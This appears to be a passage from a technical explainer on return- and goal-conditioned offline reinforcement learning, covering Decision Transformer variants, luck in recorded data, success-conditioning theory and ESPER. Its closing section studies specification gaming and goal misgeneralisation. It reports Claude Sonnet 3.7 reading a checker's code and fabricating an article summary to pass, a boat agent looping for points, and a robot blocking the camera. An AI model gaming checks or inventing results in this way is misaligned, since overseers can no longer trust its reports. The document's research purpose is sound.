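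1. It draws a number of returns at random from a narrow range around the target.
2. The transformer proposes an action for each of them.
3. The same network estimates the value of each proposed action.
4. The robot takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the target.

On recordings from half-trained policies, this check reduced the average error from 26.2 to 16.2 on HalfCheetah, from 12.9 to 10.4 on the one-legged Hopper and from 28.6 to 12.0 on the two-legged Walker. In a maze where the agent earns more the closer it is to a goal, targets of 10, 40 and 80 produced returns of 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16. Higher targets produced higher returns, but the return for the lowest target was far too high. Part of that error may be unavoidable, because the reward is positive everywhere in the maze.

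Yang and Zhang apply their correction during training. Their method, Q-ALIGN DT, also uses a value estimate, $Q(s, a)$. During training, the program changes the target by a random amount $\delta$ and compares the action $\hat a^{\delta}$ that the network now predicts with the original prediction $\hat a$. The value should move in the same direction as the target:

$$\operatorname{sgn}(\delta)\,\big(Q(s, \hat a^{\delta}) - Q(s, \hat a)\big) \ge 0.$$

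Training penalises the network only when a higher target return leads to an action of lower estimated value. The rule uses only the order of the values because estimates from a fixed dataset often have the wrong scale. Relying on their exact size could push the policy towards actions that the dataset gives no evidence for.

The table gives averages over nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots. The error is the typical difference between requested and achieved scores, and the last column gives the score when the aim was to score as high as possible. An expert scores 100.

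| Method | Error | Score when maximising |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.39 | 76.2 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.58 | incomplete |
| QT | 34.22 | 89.8 |
| QCS | 32.81 | 90.3 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.01 | 95.2 |

QT and QCS, two earlier methods, also add a value estimate to a return-conditioned network, but they use it to push the network towards high-value actions regardless of the target return. They score well above the Decision Transformer but match the target return less accurately. High scores are therefore no evidence that a policy achieves the return it was given.

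The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had smaller errors than Q-ALIGN DT on two of the three Hopper datasets. On one HalfCheetah dataset, however, Yang and Zhang measured an error of 50.15 for the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, while Tanaka and colleagues had reported 1.8 on a dataset of the same name. The two groups measured error differently, but their choice of targets probably matters more. Tanaka and colleagues chose targets within the range of recorded returns, whereas Yang and Zhang appear to have used targets from across the benchmark's whole range, most of which is higher than any return in that dataset.

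### Why an accurate return still leaves the choice open

Even if these methods always produced a return of exactly 3 when asked for 3, the delivery robot could still collide in 30% of its runs and have an alignment error of zero. All three papers measure the distance between the requested and achieved returns, which is the same for the careful run and the collision.

Better alignment with the target return could even make the robot behave worse. The robot halfway along the quick route has a remaining target of 4. A policy that is only weakly influenced by the target might finish cleanly and return 8. Its error would be 5 points, but the operator would be delighted. A policy that follows the target closely would have to lose those 5 points somewhere.

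Doctor's check doesn't distinguish between the two runs either. If a careful first move and a reckless one both have an estimated value of 3, they pass equally well. The ordering rule in Q-ALIGN DT has the same limit, because it constrains actions only through their values. Yang and Zhang prove that the rule greatly reduces the number of policies the learner has to choose among, but their proof allows several actions to share one value, and the rule doesn't distinguish between those actions.

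Their analysis starts from a result by Brandfonbrener and colleagues. Under favourable assumptions, the gap between the requested return and the average achieved return is at most of the order of

$$H^2 \left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta_p)}{N}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $N$ the number of samples, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies under consideration and $\delta_p$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data, or a much smaller set of policies, which is what the ordering rule provides. With unlimited data the gap disappears altogether. The mixture of careful runs and collisions doesn't.

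The maze used by Pei and colleagues shows how much a precise return can leave open. At each of 300 steps, the reward is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the distance to the goal. An agent that stays one unit away throughout earns $300\,e^{-1} \approx 110$. Ignoring the time spent moving, an agent that spends 219 steps two units away and 81 steps at the goal earns

$$219\,e^{-2} + 81 \approx 111.$$

The returns differ by less than 1%, but only one of the two agents ever reaches the goal. If the operator wanted the agent to reach it, she could not tell from the return whether it had, however closely the agent matched this target.

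### Targets above every recorded return

High target returns reduce the mixture of behaviours when the reward counts everything that matters, so operators have a reason to set the target as high as possible. Eventually they ask for a higher return than any recording achieved. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), an early method of this kind, trains only on target returns that occur in the data, so the network has to extrapolate to any higher target.

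In the delivery task, a target of 12 is impossible, since even an instant delivery would return only 10. During a perfect 2-second delivery, which returns 8, the remaining target is 4 points too high at every step and ends at $12 - 8 = 4$ instead of zero. The network therefore never receives an input like those in its training data.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared how two return-conditioned policies perform as the target return increases. One was the Decision Transformer, and the other was a simpler network from Emmons and colleagues that receives only the current state and the requested average reward. On Walker recordings with mostly low returns, the simpler network's performance rose with the target up to about the best recorded return, then dropped sharply. It had no such drop on two datasets with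 higher returns, and the Decision Transformer had none on any of the three.

The network's performance seems to stay steady because the network neglects the target return, the same fault that Tanaka and colleagues later criticised. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring targets it had never seen. To test this, they combined each return-to-go and state into a single item, so that the network could no longer attend to one without the other. The modified network followed the target much more closely, and its performance fell quickly once the target left the recorded range. A policy that still performs well when given an unrealistic target may therefore just be one that barely responds to targets.

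Nguyen and colleagues propose a way to train for such requests. They take the recordings with the highest returns, raise their return labels by random amounts to at least the best return in the data, and penalise the network if it then departs from the recorded action. The network thus learns to respond to a target above the data by behaving as in the best recordings. Together with extra weight on high-return recordings during training, this raised the simpler network's average score on simulated walking and running tasks by 18%. The Decision Transformer needed only the extra weight, without the penalty, and its score rose by 8%.

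A policy can sometimes earn a higher return than the best recording. If one recording begins well and another ends well, a value estimate can combine the good halves, because it learns from single steps how much return is still available. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that sequence models trained only to imitate may struggle to do this if the combined path never appears in the data. Pei and colleagues removed the best recordings from a Hopper and a Walker dataset and requested returns above those that remained. Doctor followed the targets some way past the new maximum, and did so considerably better than the Decision Transformer.

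With a value estimate in place, however, a very high target no longer asks for a particular return. If every proposed action has a value below the target, the closest value is simply the highest one, so Doctor picks the best action it can find. Yang and Zhang prove a similar result for an idealised version of their method: if the data cover every possible action, then as the target grows without limit, the policy approaches

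$$\arg\max_a Q(s, a).$$

Conditioning on the return then amounts to maximising it, so the selected behaviour depends on the reward. If the delivery reward penalises collisions, the clean 2-second run has the highest return. If it doesn't, and cutting the corner past the chair saves half a second but hits the chair, that run returns 8.5 and beats the clean one.

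## High returns obtained by luck

In the delivery task so far, the same movements always earned the same return, so a policy that copied a recording would earn the recorded return even if it copied the wrong behaviour. When chance also affects the return, a policy that copies the recorded movements may earn a different return.

Suppose the parcel robot has two routes. The usual one takes 4 seconds, so a delivery returns 6. A shortcut leads through an automatic gate. If the gate is open, the delivery takes 2 seconds and returns 8. If it is shut, the robot has to turn back, so the delivery takes 9 seconds and returns 1. The gate is open 40% of the time, so the shortcut returns $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 1 = 3.8$ on average.

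An operator who wants good deliveries might request 8, the highest return in the recordings. Every recording with that return used the shortcut, so a perfectly fitted policy always takes the shortcut and averages 3.8. The usual route would have earned 6 every time. The policy has learned the first of these two quantities, while the operator needed the second:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{return} = 8) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{return} \mid \text{action}]$$

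The first is how often an action was taken in recordings with a return of 8. The second is the average return after an action, including the times when the gate was shut.

### A gamble that more data cannot correct

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) reduces the problem to a single choice among three actions. Each action makes up a third of the recorded choices.

| Action | Payoff | Average payoff | Share of the recordings that earned 1 |
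|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice | always 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | sometimes positive, but never exactly 1 | about −5 | none |

Suppose there are 300 recordings and the operator requests a return of 1. The 100 safe choices match, and so do the 50 first gambles that won. A third of the 150 matching recordings are therefore gambles, and a policy that reproduces these proportions earns on average

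$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

With 300 million recordings, a third of the matches would still be gambles. The lost gambles are in the data, but they are labelled −6, so every gamble labelled 1 is a win. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce such a set of recordings in the real environment. When they trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of this game, its best average payoff was −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, going from 5% of the data to all five million frames didn't improve the Decision Transformer's performance.

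A more ambitious target gives a worse result. If the operator requests the second gamble's winning payoff, every matching example took that gamble, and the policy averages about −5, compared with about −2.2 for the random choices in the recorded data.

Paster and colleagues also prove when a perfectly fitted policy is certain to reach its target. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$. The condition is that, for every step,

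$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, \text{target reached}).$$

The condition requires that knowing a recording reached the target not change how likely the environment was to respond to an action in a given way. It always holds in a deterministic world, because the response was already certain. It fails for the first gamble, which wins half the time overall but every time among recordings that earned a return of 1.

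This problem rarely shows up in the standard benchmarks, because the simulated walking robots and Atari games that supplied many of the results in earlier sections are deterministic or nearly so. Real robots are less predictable, partly because facts hidden from them have the same effect as chance. Suppose some recordings show the arm swinging a kettle quickly onto the stove without a spill, only because the kettle was empty. If the camera can't show how full the kettle is, the policy can't distinguish these recordings from examples of good technique.

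### Goal images reached by accident

The same condition applies to final states, so goal images have the same problem. Emmons and colleagues train goal-conditioned and return-conditioned policies with a single formula, which does not distinguish skill from luck.

Suppose that in 100 recordings the arm places the mug on the shelf carefully, and the mug ends upright in 90. In another 100, an older policy lets go too early and drops the mug from above the shelf. It lands upright in 30. Hindsight relabelling gives all 120 upright endings the same kind of goal image, and a quarter of them are drops. A perfectly fitted policy therefore drops the mug in a quarter of its attempts, and its success rate is

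$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 75\%.$$

Careful placing alone would succeed 90% of the time. The 70 failed drops can't correct the policy, because each was labeled with its own final frame, which shows the mug on its side or on the floor.

This failure can occur even when the target is fully specified. If every attempt that matches the photograph is acceptable, so that $P(I \mid C) = 1$, the policy still fails in a quarter of its attempts. The earlier calculation assumed that a policy that copies matching recordings will itself produce a match, but when chance affects the outcome, it may not.

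### When return conditioning finds the best policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which a return-conditioned policy comes close to its target. They assume unlimited data, episodes of $H$ steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step.

1. From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded behaviour earns the target return.
2. Every action in every state has one usual result, and the probability of anything else is at most $\epsilon$. The starting state itself may be random.
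3. The program subtracts each reward from the target as the robot earns it, as the Decision Transformer does.

The average achieved return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2.$$

If $\epsilon = 0$ and the target equals the best achievable return from each starting state, the policy is optimal. The operator therefore has to know that best return in advance, and it must appear in some of the recordings.

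The term $\epsilon / \alpha$ is the frequency of surprises divided by the frequency of the target return. Suppose episodes last 10 steps, the maximum return is 10, and one action in a thousand has an unusual result. If a tenth of the recordings reach the target return, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one in a thousand reaches it, the bound is about 100, which guarantees nothing. A return that rare may have depended on one of the unusual results.

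Lowering the target would fix the gate example, since a target of 6 matches only the usual route. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no target works. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and the only returns are 1 for success and 0 for failure. In 100 recordings, the good action appears 10 times and succeeds 9 times, while the bad action appears 90 times and also succeeds 9 times. With a target of 1, the policy therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of its attempts, far below the 90% it could achieve. The only other target, 0, makes it choose the bad action almost always.

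Having too few recordings that reach the target return can ruin the policy even when the environment involves no chance. In another of their examples, the better of two first moves leads to a place where the recorded behaviour was seldom right, so most recordings that began with that move ended badly. In an episode of $H$ steps, the policy prefers the better move only if the target is above $H/2$. At most one recording in $10^{H/2}$ has a return that high, which is one in ten billion for 20 steps.

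A simulated experiment had a similar result. A point had to reach a goal region surrounded by a ring of negative reward. The recordings were random walks, which usually lost more reward in the ring than they gained in the goal region, so positive returns were extremely rare. The return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve a positive return. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal, because many more recordings then had fairly high returns.

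### Why conditioning on success still improves a policy

In the example with no good target, conditioning raised the success rate from 18% in the recorded behaviour to 50%, well short of the best achievable 90%. Russo analyses how the conditioned policy compares with the recorded behaviour.

Let $\pi_0$ be the recorded behaviour, and suppose each attempt either succeeds or fails. Write $V(s)$ for the chance of success from state $s$ if the robot continues to follow $\pi_0$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the chance if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi_0$. The advantage of an action is $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. By Bayes' rule, a policy that perfectly imitates the successful recordings is

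$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s) \left( 1 + \frac{A(s,a)}{V(s)} \right).$$

Actions with a better than average chance of success become more probable, and the others become less so. How much this helps depends on how far the actions differ. Russo measures the difference by the *action-influence*,

$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left( \frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{V(s)} \right)^2,$$

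where the standard deviation is over actions drawn from $\pi_0$. It is zero if the recordings always contain the same action in that state, or if every recorded action succeeds equally often.

Let $A(s, \pi_+)$ be the average advantage of the actions that $\pi_+$ chooses. Russo proves that in every state

$$\frac{A(s, \pi_+)}{V(s)} = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} = \mathcal{I}(s).$$

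The left side is the relative improvement from choosing one action with $\pi_+$ and then returning to $\pi_0$. The middle expression is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence $\chi^2(\pi_+ \| \pi_0)$, which measures how much $\pi_+$ differs from $\pi_0$. Substituting the formula for $\pi_+$ into both expressions confirms the identity, because each becomes the average of $(A/V)^2$ over recorded actions, which is the action-influence.

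### The trust-region theorem and its guarantee

A trust-region method looks for the largest improvement among policies that stay close to the current one. Far from recorded behaviour, estimates of what an action will achieve become unreliable, so the method limits how far the policy can move. Engineers normally choose the limit. Russo proves that imitating successes, which involves no explicit search, gives the exact solution to a problem of this kind:

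$$\max_\pi \sum_s d(s)\, A(s, \pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\, \chi^2(\pi \| \pi_0) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\, \mathcal{I}(s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in a recorded attempt, and $d^+(s)$ is the expected number in a successful attempt. The data determine the limit through the action-influence. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the improvement of any policy inside the region, and $\pi_+$ attains that bound.

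The χ² divergence divides by $\pi_0$, so it heavily penalises making a rare action common. With a limit of 1, an action that appears once in 10,000 recorded choices can rise to a probability of only about 1%. Several other methods limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and with the same limit of 1 the action could rise to about 15%.

The identity also leads to a guarantee. Choosing one action with $\pi_+$ and then following $\pi_0$ succeeds at least as often as following $\pi_0$ throughout. Switching to $\pi_+$ for the second action as well can't reduce success either, and the same holds for every later step. So

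$$V_{\pi_+}(s) \ge V(s)\,\big(1 + \mathcal{I}(s)\big).$$

Exact conditioning on the true objective therefore never lowers the chance of success, even when many of the successes came from luck. In the mug example, 60% of the recordings end upright, and the two ways of handling the mug succeed 90% and 30% of the time. The action-influence is $(0.3/0.6)^2 = 0.25$, so conditioning raises the success rate by a quarter, from 60% to the 75% calculated above.

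But the improvement can be tiny. Russo considers two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, each recorded half the time. The conditioned policy chooses them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, so its success rate is

$$0.495^2 + 0.505^2 = 0.50005,$$

up from 0.5. Always choosing the better action would give 0.505, so conditioning closes 1% of the gap. With enough recordings, anyone could see which action is better, but conditioning barely uses this information. An engineer can at least detect the failure without running the robot. The size of the policy's change equals the first-order improvement, and a program can compute that change by comparing the old and new policies on the successful recordings.

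If several policies produced the data, Russo's guarantee of a gain requires the state to include the history, since earlier actions help identify which policy was running. The gain is also measured against the pooled behaviour of all the policies. Eysenbach and colleagues instead compared conditioning with the separate policies that had produced the data for each task, which is why they could find a loss.

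Fitting errors can also reduce success more when luck is involved. In the bound given earlier, $\sqrt{M\Delta/2}$, the factor $M$ compares how often successful recordings visit a state with how often the conditioned policy does. The policy can copy the actions in those recordings but not the lucky events. If a lucky bounce occurs in every success but in only a fifth of the policy's own attempts, $M$ is at least 5. With $\Delta = 0.02$, the bound on the loss of success then rises from 0.1 (at $M = 1$) to at least 0.22.

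### A high threshold as a proxy for a high average

The guarantee covers only the event the policy conditions on. In the gambling example, conditioning on a return of 1 raises the chance of earning 1 from 50% to 83%, as it should. The policy still loses money on average, because making a return of exactly 1 more likely doesn't ensure a high average payoff.

Russo converts returns into successes by rescaling the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labeling each recording a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A recording with a rescaled return of 0.6 is labeled a success 60% of the time. The chance of success then equals the average rescaled return, so the guarantee applies to the average return.

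People usually set a threshold instead and count every return above it as a success. Russo treats such a criterion as a proxy for the true objective. Mark quantities that belong to the proxy with a tilde. The policy that imitates proxy successes is $\tilde\pi_+ = \pi_0 (1 + \tilde A / \tilde V)$, and its average true advantage is

$$A(s, \tilde\pi_+) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \left( 1 + \frac{\tilde A(s,a)}{\tilde V(s)} \right) A(s,a) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, \tilde A)}{\tilde V(s)}.$$

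The first part of the sum vanishes because true advantages average to zero under $\pi_0$, and what remains is a covariance. For conditioning on the true objective, the same calculation gives $A(s, \pi_+) = \operatorname{Var}(A) / V(s)$. Dividing one by the other, and writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations, gives

$$\frac{A(s, \tilde\pi_+)}{A(s, \pi_+)} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal{I}}(s)}{\mathcal{I}(s)}} \times \operatorname{Corr}(A, \tilde A).$$

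The square root is larger when the proxy separates the actions more sharply than the true objective does. The correlation is positive when the proxy tends to favour actions that are better under the true objective, and negative when it tends to favour worse ones. A proxy can therefore outperform the true objective if its sharper separation more than makes up for the imperfect correlation.

Both effects occur at the gate. Suppose the recordings use the two routes equally often, and divide all returns by 10 to rescale them.

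| What counts as success | Usual route chosen | Average return | Improvement relative to the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour, no conditioning | 50% | 4.9 | – |
| True objective, labels drawn in proportion to return | 61% | 5.1 | 1 |
| Return above 5 | 71% | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Return above 7 | 0% | 3.8 | −4.5 |

With a threshold of 5, the usual route always succeeds and the shortcut succeeds only when the gate is open, so the criterion separates them well. With a threshold of 7, only the shortcut can succeed, so the criterion separates them even more sharply but favors the wrong route.

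Russo shows the same pattern with 100 actions, which the recorded behaviour chooses equally often. Ninety-nine have volatile rewards that average 0.5 but tend to fall near 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and usually gives a reward close to that. Moderate to high thresholds improve the policy considerably more than conditioning on the true objective does. Very high thresholds make it worse than the recorded behaviour because they select the most volatile actions.

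The payoff distributions explain the reversal. The good action's payoff exceeds 0.8 about 92% of the time, and a typical volatile action's does about 30% of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, the figures fall to about 1.5% and 6%, so the volatile action is about four times as likely to exceed it. Even the helpful thresholds have little effect in one round. At 0.8, the good action's share rises from 1% to only about 3%, because the 99 other actions also produce high payoffs occasionally.

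A target return at the top of the recorded range works much like a very high threshold, so the common practice of requesting the maximum calls for caution.

### Repeating the step

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that one round of conditioning can end far from the best policy, and Russo shows that it never worsens performance on a correctly specified objective. These results are compatible, but they leave open what happens after many rounds. Brun and Sun (2026) answered that question in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*.

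In each round, the policy becomes the new $\pi_0$, and its own successes determine the next update. For a single choice, the probability of action $a$ after $k$ rounds is proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\, Q(a)^k.$$

In the example with success rates of 90% and 10%, each round multiplies the ratio of the good action's share to the bad action's share by 9. The good action's share rises from 10% to 50%, then 90%, then almost 99%, and the success rate rises from 18% to 50%, 82% and 89%. In Russo's example with 0.495 and 0.505, the ratio of the better action's share to the other's grows by only 2% per round, so the better action takes 230 rounds to reach a share of 99%.

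Brun and Sun prove that, for a wide class of tasks with many steps, the process converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes took. They assume that every state offers some chance of reward under the initial policy, and that expected returns are finite and well defined. For a single choice, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision. For longer tasks in which later rewards count for less, their upper bound on this number is a power of the precision, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. They see the slowness as partly an advantage, because the policy never changes abruptly.

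The proof uses the exact average return that follows each action under the current policy, and Brun and Sun leave open how many attempts it would take to estimate this well enough. In a long task, the value of an early action also depends on what the policy does later, and the policy changes in every round. Offline recordings show how the old policy continued, so a second round needs either new attempts or a separate method for estimating values. Training a policy once on a fixed dataset completes only the first round.

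Repeating the process doesn't fix a bad threshold either. If every delivery above 7 counts as a success, the probability of the usual route falls to zero in the first round and can never recover. If labels were instead drawn in proportion to the return, the policy would take the usual route about 99% of the time after ten rounds.

### Labels that average out luck

Another approach keeps the single round of training and changes the labels. ESPER, the method that Paster and colleagues propose, replaces the return a recording actually earned with the average return of recordings that behaved in the same way:

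1. One network sorts the recordings into clusters. Training rewards clusters that help to predict the robot's actions and penalises clusters that help to predict how the environment will respond.
2. The program averages the returns in each cluster and gives every recording its cluster's average as a label.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy learns from the new labels.

The penalty prevents the network from putting won and lost gambles in separate clusters. Without the part about actions, the network could avoid the penalty by putting every recording in one cluster. In the gambling example, a good clustering has one cluster per action, with labels of 1, −2.5 and about −5. A target of 1 then matches only the safe choice. At the gate, the labels would be 6 and 3.8, and no recording would have a label of 8.

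The researchers compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. In all three tasks, the best possible average return is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a player that used only that column and won when the opponent failed to block it. The paper's table lists an average return of 0.8 for the Decision Transformer, but according to the text, its return never exceeded 0.2, which is a win rate of 60%. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, so the lower figure is probably right. ESPER won nearly every game.

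Further tests on the gambling task support the explanation. Versions of ESPER performed worse when their clusters still helped to predict the environment's response. On simulated walking robots, where chance plays little part, ESPER and the Decision Transformer had broadly similar scores.

ESPER depends on a reasonable model of how the environment responds, and its competing training objectives can be sensitive to their settings. Paster and colleagues tested it only with returns and caution that an average may be less suitable for visual goals. For example, averaging a photograph of the mug on the shelf with one of it on the floor produces a blurred image that shows neither outcome clearly.

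*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) pursues the same idea for both returns and future states. It trains the policy to control only its own actions, not the environment's random responses. In theory, such a policy reliably achieves whatever return or future it is given as a target. It did better than ordinary conditioning in highly random environments, but it can't combine the good parts of different recordings. The researchers also found a counterexample to an early version of ESPER's theory, which had omitted the requirement that the policy remember the whole history.

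### Advantage labels in robot policies

The advantage labels that Amin and colleagues give their robot policy also reduce the influence of luck. Each label depends on the value function's predictions at the start and end of a stretch of the recording. These predictions are averages over many attempts, so luck after that stretch has little effect on the label.

Suppose the arm grasps the mug badly, and half a minute later the mug slips but happens to land upright. A label based on the whole return would mark the bad grasp as part of a success. An advantage label compares the value function's predictions just before and just after the grasp. If the value function can detect the bad grip from the camera image, its prediction drops, and the grasp gets a negative label despite the later luck.

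Luck within the stretch still affects the label. In the gambling example, the recorded average is about −2.2, so winning the first gamble beats it by about 3.2 and gets a positive label, just as the safe choice does. A policy conditioned on "positive" would therefore still gamble. The label would discourage gambling only if it used the gamble's average payoff of −2.5, which is slightly below the recorded average.

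The cutoff for a positive label is another threshold in Russo's sense. Amin and colleagues chose a cutoff for each task, and they note that earlier work set it to zero for every task and adjusted the strength of conditioning at run time. A stricter cutoff separates actions more sharply, but it may also select stretches in which the robot was merely lucky.

The doubling of successes per hour mentioned earlier doesn't show how much the labels reduced the effect of luck, because the robots also collected new attempts between training rounds. One could measure this effect by training two policies on the same fixed recordings, one with whole returns as labels and one with advantages, and comparing them on a task with a known element of chance.

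## Which of these failures are specification gaming

One robot might take risks because risky actions sometimes succeeded in its recorded data, while another might hit a chair because its reward doesn't account for collisions. These failures need different fixes. AI safety researchers use two terms to sort such failures by cause, *specification gaming* and *goal misgeneralisation*, though neither was coined with goal images or target returns in mind.

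Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of their examples is an agent that steers a boat in the video game Coast Runners. Its designers wanted it to finish a race quickly, and to help it learn they added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which had found a good way to collect reward.

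In goal misgeneralisation, the specification is correct and the system still pursues something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that keeps its capabilities in situations unlike its training but pursues the wrong goal there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write this as a formula. Let $R$ be the intended reward, $R'$ some other reward, and $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ the policies that maximise them. The learned policy $\pi$ misgeneralises if

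$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad\qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \ \text{ in the new situations}.$$

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do so. Otherwise they call the failure a lack of capability.

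### The CoinRun experiment

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave their agent 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right end, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, generally ignoring the coin.

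An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed.

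To see what the agent was heading for instead, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so it had learned to move right, not to reach the coin or the wall. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

In one maze experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had given it no way to tell whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape. The mug photograph is ambiguous in the same way. It has 1,024 readings, and which one the network follows depends on how it generalises.

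Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how much reward the agent earns. The circling boat earned plenty, whereas the CoinRun agent earned nothing whenever it missed the coin. The distinction is less clear under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, which counts the choice of training environment as part of the specification, so that 100,000 levels with the coin in the same place are a faulty specification too. Shah and colleagues keep the terms apart by asking whether the feedback was wrong or merely left several goals open. In CoinRun every reward was right, but the rewards fitted "move right" as well as "get the coin".

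### Two specifications instead of one

The reward in CoinRun both trains the agent and defines success when the agent is tested. An outcome-conditioned policy uses a separate specification for each. Engineers train it on labelled recordings, and later an operator, who may not be one of them, specifies the desired outcome with a photograph or a target return.

Hindsight labels are always correct because they record the outcome that occurred, but the attempts they label can still be bad examples to learn from. No engineer who wanted reliable placing would have picked the lucky drops that left the mug upright as examples, even though their goal images are correct.

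The target supplied in use can describe the operator's wish badly, though as a request it cannot be false. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. It separates reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit a flawed reward, from "deployment-time specification gaming", in which it exploits flaws in the task it receives in use. In one of the paper's tests, a model had to complete a set of tasks, one of which had an empty description file. The automatic check only tested whether every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code and then made up a summary of an article that didn't exist.

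Shah and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a gap between what the designers want and the objective they write down, and goal misgeneralisation to a gap between the written objective and the behaviour. For a goal-image policy, the written objective could be the training labels or the photograph. Whether the specification was correct and how we classify the failure can both depend on which one we mean.

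### A test in three questions

It helps to take the target supplied in use as the literal specification and then to ask about each failure:

1. Did the behaviour match the literal target?
2. Would the operator have accepted it?
3. Was the cause the target, the learned reading of it, or lack of skill or luck?

In the notation used earlier, a match that the operator rejects lies in $C$ but not in $I$, and only such a match can be specification gaming under the 2020 definition. If the operator accepts the attempt, there is no failure to classify, however odd the method. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum of unexpected solutions, with a celebrated winning move by the Go program AlphaGo at one end and a robot that flips a block instead of stacking it at the other. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Asking the operator avoids this problem, provided she can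 see everything that matters about the attempt.

The behaviour alone seldom reveals the cause of a failure. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful questions, so it learned to be informative even when the answer could do harm. Or the people who rated its answers may have preferred the harmful ones, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was correct.

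Offline data make this easier, because the engineer still has the recordings and can look for the bad behaviour among those that match the target. If some of the matching recordings end with the mug in mid-air, a policy that leaves it there is reproducing its data accurately. If none do, the likely cause is the network's generalisation or a lack of skill, and a little extra training on the missing movement would help to tell these two apart. To detect luck, the engineer can repeat the same actions from the same start and see how often they work.

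More than one answer can be right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a badly specified goal can also generalise badly.

### Five failures put to the test

| Failure | Matches the literal target? | Acceptable? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying to match irrelevant details | usually not | no | over-specified target, and a reading that gives every detail weight |
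| Stopping at a near match, with the can on its side | only by a loose standard | no | learned reading or lack of skill |
| Blocking the camera | yes, as far as the judges could see | no | target |
| Collision that the reward ignores | yes | no | target |
| Gamble that once paid | only if it pays again | only if it pays again | luck in the recordings |

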